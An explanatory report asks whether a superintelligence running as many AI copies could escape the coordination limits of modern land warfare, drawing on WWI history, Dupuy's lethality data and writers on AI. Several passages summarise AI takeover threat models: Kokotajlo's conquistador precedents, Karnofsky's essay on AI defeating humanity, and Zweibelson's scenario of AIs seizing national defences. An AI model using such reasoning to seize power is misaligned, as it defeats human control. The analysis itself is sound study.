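# Whether a superintelligence could overcome the coordination limits behind modern-system warfare

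## What the modern system is and what the question asks

The modern system is a set of methods that lets ground troops survive and keep moving under modern firepower. The name comes from *Military Power* (2004), political scientist Stephen Biddle's study of why armies win and lose battles. Small units use cover and concealment, spread out, fire to make the enemy take cover, move in independent groups and combine different weapons. Larger formations add depth, reserves and the concentration of force at chosen points. European armies worked out most of this between 1914 and 1918. Biddle argues that armies that master the system have had an advantage ever since over those that have not, and that many never master it.

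The system is hard to carry out partly because thousands of separate people, often frightened and out of contact, must time their actions to one another. An AI running as many copies of one program might not have this problem. The question is how much that would change. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task, might escape the limits that have shaped land warfare for a century, or firepower, terrain and missing information might still force it to use the same methods.

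### Why open, massed movement became deadly

In the seventy or so years before 1914, armies' firepower improved much faster than their mobility. According to *Military Developments of World War I* (2015), an article in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, bolt-action rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery had drastically raised the rate of fire, while attackers still crossed a field at the pace of a man or a horse. The armies of August 1914 tried to manoeuvre in the open, but their soldiers soon learned that they could hardly survive above ground and dug in. By the end of the year, two roughly parallel lines of trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea.

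A commander willing to use enough shells and lose enough men could always take the enemy's front trench, and usually the second line too, but the attack then failed. Fresh infantry had to walk, and horses had to drag the guns, over ground that the bombardment had wrecked, while the defender brought up reserves by road and rail. Attackers also lost touch with their own artillery. Once they left the trenches, where telephones worked well enough, they relied on messengers, who had the highest casualty rate of any job in the war and could take hours to deliver a correction. Planners therefore scheduled artillery fire in advance. In a creeping barrage, the shelling moved forward on a timetable and the infantry followed as closely as they dared. If a surviving machine gun held them up, the barrage still moved forward on schedule.

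Armies found the answers piecemeal. In May 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, proposed sending small teams with light machine guns and grenades ahead of the main attack to find and silence the German machine guns. A German captain, Wilhelm Rohr, developed similar tactics with an experimental assault detachment. At Riga in September 1917 the German Eighth Army attacked in leaps, with groups taking turns to fire and move, and its leading troops bypassed strongpoints, leaving them to the heavier units behind. German gunners meanwhile stopped trying to obliterate defences over days or weeks and instead fired for a few hours, to stun the defenders just long enough for the infantry to attack. Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. *Warfare 1914-1918*, another article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the French testing infiltration tactics in 1915 and treats the usual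 attribution to the Germans as a mistake.

The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, shows how much the method mattered. The British army suffered 57,000 casualties, nearly 20,000 of them killed. That day the neighbouring French Sixth Army took all its objectives with 1,590 casualties. The French attacked with a smaller force and against a different stretch of the German line, so the figures do not measure skill alone. But both armies faced the same kinds of weapon, and the French had spent 1915 learning how to advance against them. Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, blamed poor British artillery preparation and a failure to clear the trenches that the first waves had passed. Two weeks later, attacking in darkness with a heavier bombardment, the British did much better.

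The two armies differed that day in force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons, as distinct from how many it has or how good they are. One part of force employment is combined arms, which means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers, aircraft and, today, drones together so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. According to 1914-1918-online's *On the Road to Modern War*, the British built the first modern combined-arms team from infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft, with radio to coordinate them, though radio was still at an early stage of development.

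The parts of the modern system depend on one another. Troops who spread out and hide are harder to hit, but they are too few in any one place to overpower a machine gun and too far apart to hear one officer. Others have to suppress the gun while they move, and small-unit leaders have to decide for themselves when to go and by what route. Each step away from the massed line reduces losses but makes the force harder to direct.

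### A platoon crossing open ground

A platoon is a unit of thirty to forty soldiers under a junior officer. According to The Long, Long Trail's *Infantry platoons in offensive action*, a British unit that met a strongpoint before 1917 tended to take cover and wait under fire for its neighbours to catch up. In February 1917 the General Staff issued new instructions, *Training of Platoons for Offensive Action*, which described a typical platoon as four sections of nine: hand-grenade throwers, a Lewis light machine gun team, riflemen, and rifle grenadiers, who fired grenades from their rifles. The machine gunners and rifle grenadiers pinned the strongpoint while the riflemen and grenade throwers worked round its side and took it from behind.

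Platoons still do much the same. Under the U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), one squad takes cover, usually with a machine gun, and suppresses every known or suspected enemy position while another squad moves. Under fire, soldiers rush for three to five seconds at a time, because a longer rush would let an enemy gunner track them, and they try to end each rush behind solid cover. A soldier who runs four metres a second gains 12 to 20 metres per rush, so crossing 200 metres of open ground takes at least ten rushes. The moving squad normally goes no further than two-thirds of the effective range of the weapons supporting it. If those weapons are effective to 600 metres, it stops by 400 metres and covers the rear squad as it moves up.

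Before a bound, the platoon leader tells and shows the squad leaders where the enemy is, if known, where the covering squad is, and the next position and the route to it. They also need to know what to do on arrival, what signal will show that the moving squad is ready to cover the others, and how they will receive their next orders. The covering squad must start firing before the others get up and keep firing while they are exposed. Close to the objective, it has to shift its fire away just as the assault arrives, because shifting too early lets the defenders recover and shoot, and shifting too late hits its own side. Observers have to time shifts in any artillery fire the same way. An assault that stops or turns back at this stage can suffer very heavy losses. A brigade attack requires this coordination across dozens of platoons, with artillery, engineers and aircraft on the same schedule.

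### Biddle's claim about who gains from better weapons

Analysts have mostly explained victory by numbers or by technology. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), a commentary from the Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies combat data, lists these as the main rivals to Biddle's explanation, force employment. Biddle argues that the effects of numbers and technology depend on how the two sides fight.

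Weapons have grown steadily more lethal since about 1900, above all against targets in the open. An army that uses the modern system offers few such targets, so its enemy gains little from better weapons, while an army that cannot use it stays exposed and suffers heavier losses with each new generation of weapons. The gap in fighting power between the two therefore widens over time. When both armies use the system, outcomes change surprisingly little, even over decades of new equipment. A larger army likewise benefits from its size only if its troops survive long enough to fight.

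To test this, Biddle chose battles that should be hard to explain with the rival theories. In March 1918, the Germans broke through the British front in Operation Michael with few tanks and a limited advantage in numbers. In July 1944, the British massed tanks, aircraft and superior numbers for Operation Goodwood, but failed against a deep, well-hidden German defence. Biddle attributes the very low Coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War to the use of advanced weapons against badly exposed Iraqi troops. In simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis used better tactics. Together with the accompanying statistical tests, these cases make a good argument that numbers and technology are not enough to explain outcomes, but they are weaker support for forecasting. The Dupuy Institute points out that Biddle himself rated the record of predictions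 from force employment as poor.

The theory is also limited to mid- to high-intensity fighting for territory on land, and it measures success by casualties, ground and time. A superintelligence that won a war by sabotage or persuasion would not disprove it. Biddle has maintained his view of land warfare. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) saw evolutionary change there and a weak case for revolution, though he was writing before the drone fighting of the following years.

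### Executing the system and escaping it

Besides superintelligence, defined above, this report uses three terms. AI copies are many running instances of one trained model, which start with the same skills and dispositions. A coordination limit is a shortfall in performance caused by the difficulty of getting many separate minds to plan, communicate, learn and act together. Ferdinand Foch, who taught strategy before the First World War and commanded the Allied armies at its end, described one when he warned that "the armies have outgrown the brains of the people who direct them" (quoted in 1914-1918-online). A physical constraint is a limit set by weapons, terrain, movement, energy or supply, which holds however well the actor thinks. The British on the Somme faced a coordination limit because their volunteers were only partly trained, and a physical constraint because their guns could not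 move forward quickly over cratered ground.

People who expect a superintelligence to transform land warfare may mean that it would execute the modern system better than humans do, moving between cover faster, timing actions more precisely and making fewer mistakes. Or they may mean that it could win without the system, even with its forces massed or moving in the open. Evidence that it could execute the system better does not show that it could win without it.

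Suppose AI copies control every machine in the platoon. Most of the leader's order becomes trivial, because each copy can hold the whole plan and, as long as the radios work, a squad can instantly announce that it is ready. The covering gun can shift its fire at exactly the right moment. These changes improve execution, but the two-thirds rule remains because it follows from how far a gun can usefully shoot. The short rush also remains, because its length depends on how quickly the enemy can aim. If software aims the enemy's guns too, three seconds in the open may already be too long. Somebody or something also still has to observe where the enemy is.

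Armies may thus need the system because of firepower, and few of them may master it because of human limits. If so, a superintelligence would far outfight human armies that use the system poorly, but enemy firepower would still force its own forces to move from cover to cover.

Biddle allowed that a weapon able to find and destroy any target reliably, whatever the terrain or cover, would overturn the modern system, but he saw none coming when he wrote. A commander with very cheap machines might also do without the modern system by accepting the loss of most of them in the open, which no human army could do for long. Success would then depend on whether factories could replace the machines faster than the defender could destroy them, and better coordination at the front would not ensure that.

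### Three positions

Some argue that the limits are human, because people are hard to train, hard to command and easily frightened, and that AI copies would avoid most of these problems. Others argue that the limits are physical, because lethal fire, terrain and supply would force any attacker to disperse and hide, however well its parts cooperated. Still others argue that the limits are informational, because commanders fail mainly due to what they cannot see, and no amount of thinking can replace missing observations.

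They differ first on why troops spread out. The American military analyst Trevor Dupuy traced growing dispersion to growing lethality, and The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* reports that he attributed this to fear, a human factor. If fear were the whole cause, fearless machines could bunch together. But Dupuy also wrote that troops disperse to reduce the effect of firepower. This physical reason would also apply to machines, because a shell that lands among bunched machines destroys several of them whether or not they are afraid.

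Another disagreement is about how far intelligence can substitute for observation. The U.S. Army tells its platoon leaders that they will never have all the information they need about the enemy. Someone who thinks the limits are human can reply that many copies of a superintelligence would pool what each of them sees and infer much of the rest. Someone who thinks the limits are informational will answer that the enemy hides and lies to spoil such inferences. If the limits are physical, troops who knew the positions of all the enemy's machine guns would still have to get past them.

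Much also depends on the opponent. AI copies fighting a human army might have an advantage in coordination that no army has had before. That advantage would disappear against an equally capable AI, and Biddle's finding about two armies that both know the method might apply again.

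## The case that the limits are human and AI copies would escape them

On this view, armies struggle with the modern system because they are made up of people. Soldiers take months or years to train, and they tire, get scared and misunderstand orders. Their commanders can keep track of only a few units at a time and often hear bad news late. AI copies would have few of these problems, so they could carry out the system better than any human army has.

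Much of the case comes from sources about digital minds or companies in general. Only some of them cover war, and fewer cover battle, so applying their arguments to a platoon or a brigade often requires an inference not found in them.

### The advantages claimed for copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones in *Superintelligence* (2014). One is that software is easy to copy. A new copy has all the skills of the original, whereas a human is born helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned. The list, which also appears in the research group AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, does not mention armies.

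In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this to companies in which AIs do all the work. He was only 25% sure that his description was roughly right. He imagined Google with a million copies of its best engineers, each with the original's judgement and unwritten know-how. Because so many copies would share the cost of training, the company could afford to give them far deeper expertise than it could give any one employee. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

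An army could train one AI platoon and copy it, or do the same with a combined-arms battalion whose infantry, tanks and guns had practised together. The British army of 1916 had to train each of its volunteer battalions separately. An army of copies would also lose less experience through casualties. When a human unit loses its veterans, their replacements have to learn the job again, but a new machine could start with almost everything the destroyed one had learned.

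AI copies could keep sharing what they learned during a war. Bostrom suggested that a billion copies might periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. In the First World War, 21 months passed between Laffargue's proposal and the British platoon instructions. If its units could still communicate, an army of copies that found a better way past a machine gun in the morning might be using it everywhere by the afternoon.

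Bostrom also pointed out that processors, unlike brains, do not tire after a few hours of work. His list leaves out fear, but Carl Shulman (2010) discussed a related issue, the willingness to be deleted, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Some brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, might accept deletion for the sake of their group because near-identical copies would carry on. Their owner could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job and then delete that copy. Shulman thought this might raise output several times over on jobs that take less than an hour.

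He applied the point to war with the extreme example of a country that can destroy its rival by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster, but a society of self-sacrificing copies could rebuild its numbers afterwards and might accept the loss.

The lack of fear would change how fire and movement works in an ordinary attack. Suppressive fire would still pin human defenders, but attacking machines would stop only when something hit or blinded them. Fearlessness would also help AI defenders, because a machine gun that kept firing under bombardment until a shell destroyed it would be harder to approach than one whose crew took cover. If both armies were AI, the lack of fear might therefore make attacking harder.

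AI copies should communicate faster and more exactly than humans. Bostrom noted that nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. He was explaining how large a single mind could be, but radio signals travel at the same speed and cross a 30-kilometre front in a ten-thousandth of a second. Patel expected copies to send one another their internal representations, the numerical form in which a model holds information, without turning them into words. He predicted "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", although he acknowledged in a footnote that having to compress a thought into a short message can be useful.

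On a battlefield, the gain would be greatest when two units have to act at the same instant, as when a covering gun shifts its fire just before the assault arrives. But Patel was describing copies in data centres. Machines in the field would depend mostly on radio, which the enemy would try to jam.

Human armies also suffer because their members want different things. Services compete for money and missions, and subordinates hide failures from their superiors. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example of bad reporting in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was. Superiors judged KGB agents by the information they brought in, so the agents fed the system false reports.

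Bostrom argued that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such conflicts of purpose. Patel made a similar argument about companies, where employees often pursue their own interests at the firm's expense. Shulman applied the idea to armed forces, arguing that a government could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively and then copy it billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military".

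Experience might still change a copy's values, so Shulman proposed replacing each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would make it harder to learn in the way Bostrom described, because each replacement would lack what the previous copy had learned. The army could save a new version after each important lesson, but it would have to test that version's loyalties again before copying it.

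Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees this kind of obedience as a danger. Business Today (2026) reported his warning that human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, whereas a single leader might control an army of ten million drones. In terms of fighting power alone, though, such obedience is an advantage.

The last claimed advantage is that one planner could attend to every unit. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre observed that squads generally have seven to fourteen members and that each higher level of an army usually combines three to five units. He attributed both figures to the limits of human cognition. Commanders also restrict how many units manoeuvre independently near each other, so that the units do not shoot one another by mistake. Scharre argued that an AI could coordinate hundreds or thousands of independently moving elements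 and would not need these levels of command.

Patel similarly claimed that copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, and that only the supply of computing power would limit how much they could oversee. In a human army, a platoon's request for artillery may have to pass through several people before a gun fires. A planner that tracked every platoon and gun could send the next shell wherever it would help most.

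### From companies to battlefields

Scharre makes the most direct claims about ground combat, and they mostly concern better execution. By his figures, defenders fired an average of about two shots at each advancing soldier in the Napoleonic era and about 200 by 1916. He expects AI to make battlefields even more lethal by helping armies find exposed forces and hit them quickly. His main proposal for fighting in these conditions is the swarm, a group of unmanned systems that share information and adjust to one another without a human steering each one. They would scatter under attack and converge when an opportunity arose. Human squads already try to disperse and move independently, and a swarm would do more of both.

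Scharre also expects a large gain from speed. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because people react too slowly. He told Rodriguez that similar automation might spread along a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side and humans giving general guidance, like coaches on the sidelines. Chen Hanghui of China's Army Command College has described the same prospect as a "singularity", the point where people can no longer follow the fighting and must leave most decisions to machines.

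If one side's machines decide faster, the other side comes under pressure to give up human control too. But Scharre thinks swarming across a whole battlefield is decades away, if it happens at all. He assumes that human militaries will adopt the technology gradually, and a superintelligence might not have to wait for them.

Amodei made a bolder military claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that millions or billions of armed drones, with a powerful AI controlling them locally and a stronger one coordinating them across the world, "could be an unbeatable army". If only one country's military had such AI, he thought the result would resemble a war between humans and mice.

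Coordination is only part of Amodei's reason. He also expected AI to design better drones, speed up their manufacture and make them more resistant to electronic attack. He thought an opponent with comparable AI could resist. If such an army won by replacing its losses, manufacturing would explain much of its success.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, relies even more on the number of copies. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies would start without bodies, so they would need robots, weapons or human allies to fight a land battle. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs would coordinate, so his essay is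 not evidence that they would.

### The conquistador precedent

Small forces have sometimes overcome much larger ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens the only country with superintelligence to the Spaniards who overran the Aztec empire. The comparison is one sentence in a passage about superweapons and faster military innovation, so it is not a claim about coordination.

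The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already made a longer version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (March 2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo attributed these victories to somewhat better technology, together with better strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests. An AI might likewise need only a modest lead over its opponents.

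The main objection is that Old World diseases mattered much more than technology or strategy. One reader argued this in a long reply to the essay, drawing on Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before Cortés's final victory. In the Inca empire it killed the emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited, and within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. The reader added that Europeans failed to conquer African societies, whose people had immunity to these diseases, until the late 19th century.

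Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best counterexample is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war and sometimes faced enemies with more cannon. But Afonso had better ships and wanted only to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

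Local allies weaken the comparison further. For the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. Spaniards made up at most about 1% of the attacking army, and the two sides may have been about equal in number.

The Spaniards also brought steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. That may be right, but nobody can test it, and we cannot separate the effect of good planning from that of steel and horses using the history alone.

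The conquistadors' victories are even weaker evidence about coordination, because the conquistadors were fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could win even while competing fiercely with one another. If so, the precedent shows the value of diplomacy against a divided enemy, but it has little bearing on whether AI copies with a common aim could cross a field under machine-gun fire.

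### The singleton in military writing

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can solve every major coordination problem. Ben Zweibelson discussed the idea for a military readership in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), imagining a superintelligence that directs a country's entire defence, including its nuclear strategy, and perhaps later the whole of society.

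Zweibelson distinguishes a singleton from a network of cooperating minds, whose members can reach different judgements and change course on their own. By that test, AI copies that each decided how to fight would be a very well-coordinated army, and would become a singleton only if one authority made every important decision.

Zweibelson expects countries to race to build a singleton, because the first to succeed would probably stop its rivals from finishing theirs. He also suggests that a singleton could make war impossible for people to understand, since all existing theories of war are human inventions. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) describes a scenario in which an American AI takes control of all US defences in May 2030 and a Chinese AI responds within 12 hours. The two destroy each other in a "phantasmal" war that humans cannot see, and nearly all advanced technology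 stops working. In 2023 he thought such systems were decades away, but by 2026 he expected AI beyond human ability within ten years.

The 2023 article makes no claim about combined arms, and the scenario bypasses land battle. Its two AIs are also evenly matched, so superior coordination does not save either of them. A superintelligence might understand war in ways that people cannot, which is a good reason to be uncertain about how it would fight. Theories of war may be human inventions, but shell splinters would hit a machine whatever theory it followed, so this uncertainty gives little reason to think that a dispersed, well-hidden defence would stop working.

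### What the case requires

The case first requires that human armies fall far short of what the modern system can offer. Measured differences between armies help show the size of this shortfall, but they only compare humans with other humans, and even the best army may be far from perfect execution. If the best armies already get most of the system's benefits, AI copies could outfight poor armies but have only a small advantage over good ones.

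Even copies with the same skills and aims must coordinate, because each machine sees a different part of the battlefield and may reach a different conclusion about what to do next. They are also likely to share weaknesses. Scharre warned Rodriguez that AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data, and a decoy that fooled one copy might fool them all. Finding out how well copies coordinate requires measuring how teams of AI agents behave, because neither success in strategy games nor the assumption that identical programs will cooperate settles the question.

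Finally, the coordination has to work while an enemy is trying to disrupt it. Each machine would keep its skill, its aims and its lack of fear even if every radio failed, but shared learning and a single planner depend on links that an enemy can jam or destroy. Without those links, an army of copies would have to fight as skilled small units using their own judgement, much as the modern system already requires of human soldiers.

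## The case that firepower and terrain bind every army

On the physical view, enemy fire would force AI copies to fight in small, scattered groups even if every radio worked. The evidence comes from human armies, so anyone making this argument also has to show that the same pressures would act on machines.

### Deadlier weapons and lower daily losses

In 1964, the US Army wanted to know how earlier armies had adapted to more lethal weapons, as background to 45 classified studies of tactical nuclear war. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017), the Army hired the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, and Dupuy directed the work. Twenty-one authors wrote 58 case studies, and Dupuy looked for a pattern in them.

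Dupuy compared weapons as different as swords and howitzers using a theoretical lethality index, which estimates how many casualties a weapon could cause in an hour if people stood one per square metre. The index accounts for rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability and mobility. In *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare*, Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986) give hand-to-hand weapons a score of 23, an 18th-century flintlock 43, a First World War machine gun 3,463 and a 105 mm howitzer 657,215. They also estimated the total score of all the weapons in a typical army of 100,000 and divided it by the area the army occupied.

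| Period | Area per soldier (m²) | Total lethality index of the army (millions) | Index per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 10 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 200 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 257.5 | 14.3 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 2,475 | 233 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 27,500 | 1,281 | 0.47 |
| 1973 Arab-Israeli War | 35,000 | 1,650 | 0.47 |

By 1973, an army had 825 times the potential lethality of an ancient one, but each soldier had 3,500 times as much space. Between Napoleon and the First World War, however, weapons improved faster than armies spread out, and potential lethality per square metre more than tripled.

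Daily losses fell over the long run. Around 1630, a winning army typically lost 15% of its troops in a day of battle and a losing army 30%. American divisions in combat lost an average of 13% a day in the Civil War, 4% in 1918 and 1.2% in the Second World War. *Dupuy's Verities* (Woodford, 2019) quotes Dupuy's observation that loss rates for soldiers and tanks in 1973 were close to those in the intensive battles of the Second World War, despite almost thirty years of new weapons.

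War as a whole did not become safer. Before 1900 a battle usually lasted a day or less, and the next came weeks or months later. In the 20th century, troops fought day after day. In 1918, American ground forces suffered casualties at an annual rate of 53% of their strength, compared with 10% in the Mexican War of 1846–48, even though their divisions' daily losses in combat had halved.

Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, checked Dupuy's pattern against a database of about 600 engagements. He measured dispersion as soldiers per kilometre of front, because it is hard to tell how deep a unit stood. He divides the record, which ends in 1991, into four periods:

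- From 1600 to 1815, dispersion stayed roughly constant and depended on things other than firepower.
- From 1816 to 1905, armies spread out as weapons improved, and daily losses fell.
- From 1912 to 1920, battles became long and fronts continuous, and armies went on spreading out.
- From 1937, troops were far more dispersed and daily losses much lower. Dispersion had outrun lethality on the way into this period, but within it the two grew at about the same rate.

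These figures support the general trend but do not fit a simple law. The density of troops along the front was about the same in the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War, yet daily losses were lower in the Civil War, even though its rifles were better. From the First World War to the Second, density fell by about a third and losses fell by much more. Lawrence tried to fit a formula linking dispersion to casualties and could not. He suggested that analysts look instead at everything soldiers do to avoid being hit, including spreading out, fighting at longer range, and using cover and concealment.

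Armies were also slow to adapt. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) traces the end of close formations to a series of inventions that began with the accurate long-range rifle of the 1850s. It finds that armies did not fully absorb these weapons until the Germans introduced new combat teams in 1918. A superintelligence might work out the right tactics for a new weapon in weeks instead of sixty years, which would give it a large lead over human armies. But those tactics might still be to spread out and take cover.

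### What spreading out achieves

When a shell bursts over a field without being aimed at anyone in particular, the expected losses depend on how many people are nearby. Ehrenfeld (1959), in *Variability of Lethal Area*, explains the standard calculation. Each weapon has a lethal area, and multiplying it by the density of troops on the ground gives the expected number of casualties:

expected losses = lethal area × density

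In the simplest case, a shell disables everyone within a fixed radius R and nobody beyond it. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) gives the lethal area in this case as πR², which is about 1,257 square metres for a radius of 20 metres. At the average Napoleonic density of one soldier per 200 square metres, such a shell would disable about six people. Disabling one person would take two shells on average at First World War density, and 28 at the density of 1973. An army that spreads over ten times the area cuts its expected losses to a tenth.

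These numbers are only averages, and real troops cluster. Ehrenfeld calculated that a single uncertain input could make an estimate of a weapon's mean lethal area wrong by as much as 70%, and warned against using the estimate to predict the result of any one attack. But the tenfold reduction does not depend on the exact lethal area. It applies to machines as well as soldiers, although armour would reduce the lethal area.

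*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) extends this reasoning to a whole battle. If R guns fire at random into an area A that contains G enemy units, the enemy loses units at a rate of rRG/A, where r is the effectiveness of each gun. Doubling the area halves the rate. If the guns can aim at individual targets, the rate becomes rR and the area no longer matters.

Washburn gives a formula for how much better aim helps. Suppose that a shell's errors scatter around its target with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Its chance of disabling that target is:

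P = 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²)

For the same 20-metre shell, the chance is 0.5% if σ is 200 metres, 39% if it is 20 and 86% if it is 10. The gap is even wider for rifles. Bellamy and Zajtchuk, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons*, cite the conventional world-war estimate of roughly 10,000 small-arms rounds for each person wounded by a bullet; snipers in Vietnam needed about 1.5.

Losses to precise fire depend on how many targets the enemy can see and how many shots it has. For example, a defender with 50 guided weapons, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, should destroy about 40 of 100 vehicles if it can see them all. If it can see only 10, it can destroy at most 10. Moving the vehicles further apart doesn't change these losses unless it also makes them harder to find or takes some of them out of range.

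Concealment and cover therefore matter more than spacing once fire becomes precise. MacKay gives the example of tanks inside the edge of a wood, which can aim at an enemy that has to fire back blindly. How long they could stay hidden from a superintelligence depends partly on the information it has, but cover works even against an enemy that knows where its target is. A direct-fire gun cannot hit a tank behind a hill, even if its crew knows the tank's exact position.

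Better coordination could make enemy fire more dangerous. Artillery caused 40–50% of battle casualties before 1850 but 8–10% after 1860, once riflemen could hit exposed gunners from as far away as the next ridge. In the world wars, it caused more than half. Dupuy and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the field telephone, which let guns fire from behind hills while an observer corrected their aim. Better communication between a few people thus forced everyone within range of the guns to take more cover.

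Dupuy suspected that poor coordination also protects large armies. The Dupuy Institute reports his calculation that a company of 200 is about seven times as exposed as an army group of 100,000, but can suffer a casualty rate up to 70 times as high. He attributed the remaining tenfold difference to friction, the confusion and delay that build up when many people fight together. He inferred friction from what exposure could not explain, so the tenfold figure may include other causes. But if he was right, AI copies with little friction would use the same weapons much more effectively. Two such armies fighting each other would have even more reason than human armies to spread out and hide.

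### The price of dispersion

Spreading out helps an army because expected losses to area fire are inversely proportional to the area it occupies, while the distances between its units grow only with the square root of that area. On an even grid, soldiers with 10 square metres each stand about 3 metres apart, and soldiers with 35,000 square metres each stand 187 metres apart. An army that spreads over ten times the area cuts its expected losses by 90% but puts its units only 3.2 times further apart. However, each soldier or sensor has ten times as much ground to watch, and gaps an enemy can slip through become harder to close.

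A dispersed army also takes longer to concentrate. By Dupuy's figures, 100,000 troops held a front of about 14 kilometres in the First World War and 48 kilometres in the Second. Soldiers marching at 4 kilometres an hour would need about three and a half hours to cross the shorter front, while trucks averaging 20 kilometres an hour could cross the longer one in under two and a half. Dupuy and colleagues conclude that motor vehicles made the wider dispersion safe because reserves could still arrive in time to stop a breakthrough.

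AI copies could shorten the time an army takes to respond to an attack, but its reserves would still have to drive to the battle. Suppose that a human headquarters takes two hours to recognise an attack and order up its reserves, which then drive for two and a half hours. If AI copies did both of the headquarters' tasks instantly, the reserves would arrive after two and a half hours instead of four and a half. That difference could decide a battle, but to save more time the army would need faster vehicles, better roads or reserves closer to the front, where they would be easier to hit.

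In Lawrence's scheme, better command and control allows an army to disperse further rather than directly multiplying its strength. On that reasoning, AI copies might operate much further apart than human platoons can, which would extend the modern system rather than escape it.

An army has less need to move if it concentrates its fire instead of its troops. The Dupuy Institute's *The Principle Of Mass On The Future Battlefield* reports that some American planners want smaller, faster formations that can mass large amounts of firepower. A planner that tracked every gun would be very good at massing fire, but the guns would still have limited range and ammunition. The US Army also has to prepare to secure wide areas, which requires forces on the ground.

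Dispersed units are vulnerable if the enemy concentrates first. MacKay shows that under the Lanchester square law, a model of aimed fire in which numbers count more than individual quality, a force has only half its strength if the enemy can fight its two halves one after the other. A force can avoid this by refusing battle, but it may then have to give up ground. The American colonel Scales found in his study of four wars after 1945 that hard-pressed enemies could escape heavy firepower by dispersing and regrouping to fight elsewhere. Those wars generally had no fixed fronts, and an army that has to hold a bridge or a city cannot escape this way.

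If units are 3.2 times as far apart, a supply truck that visits each of them in turn also has to drive roughly 3.2 times as far, so it uses more fuel and spends longer within reach of the enemy. With good planning, an army can choose the best route and avoid unnecessary trips, but it still has to carry the weight of every shell over the distance.

### Speed, energy, payload and obstacles

The time an attacker spends under fire depends on the range of the enemy's weapons and the attacker's speed. According to Dupuy and colleagues, the new rifle bullets of the mid-19th century raised effective range from less than 200 metres to more than 1,000. Infantry advancing at 1.5 metres a second would have spent about two minutes under fire before the change and about eleven after it. A machine moving at 10 metres a second could cross 1,000 metres in 100 seconds, so speed can offset range. But mud, craters,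 trees and rubble slow even a perfectly driven vehicle, and a faster machine has less chance to use small folds in the ground as cover.

Energy limits what machines can carry and how far they can go. A hovering drone stays up by pushing air downwards, and with the same rotors the power it needs rises with its weight to the power of 1.5. If a load doubles the drone's weight, it needs about 2.8 times the power, so a battery that would have lasted 30 minutes lasts less than 11. A larger battery adds more weight. Ground vehicles can carry heavier weapons and armour, but they need fuel and passable ground. A superintelligence might relax these limits by designing much better batteries and motors, but an enemy with access to the same designs would benefit too.

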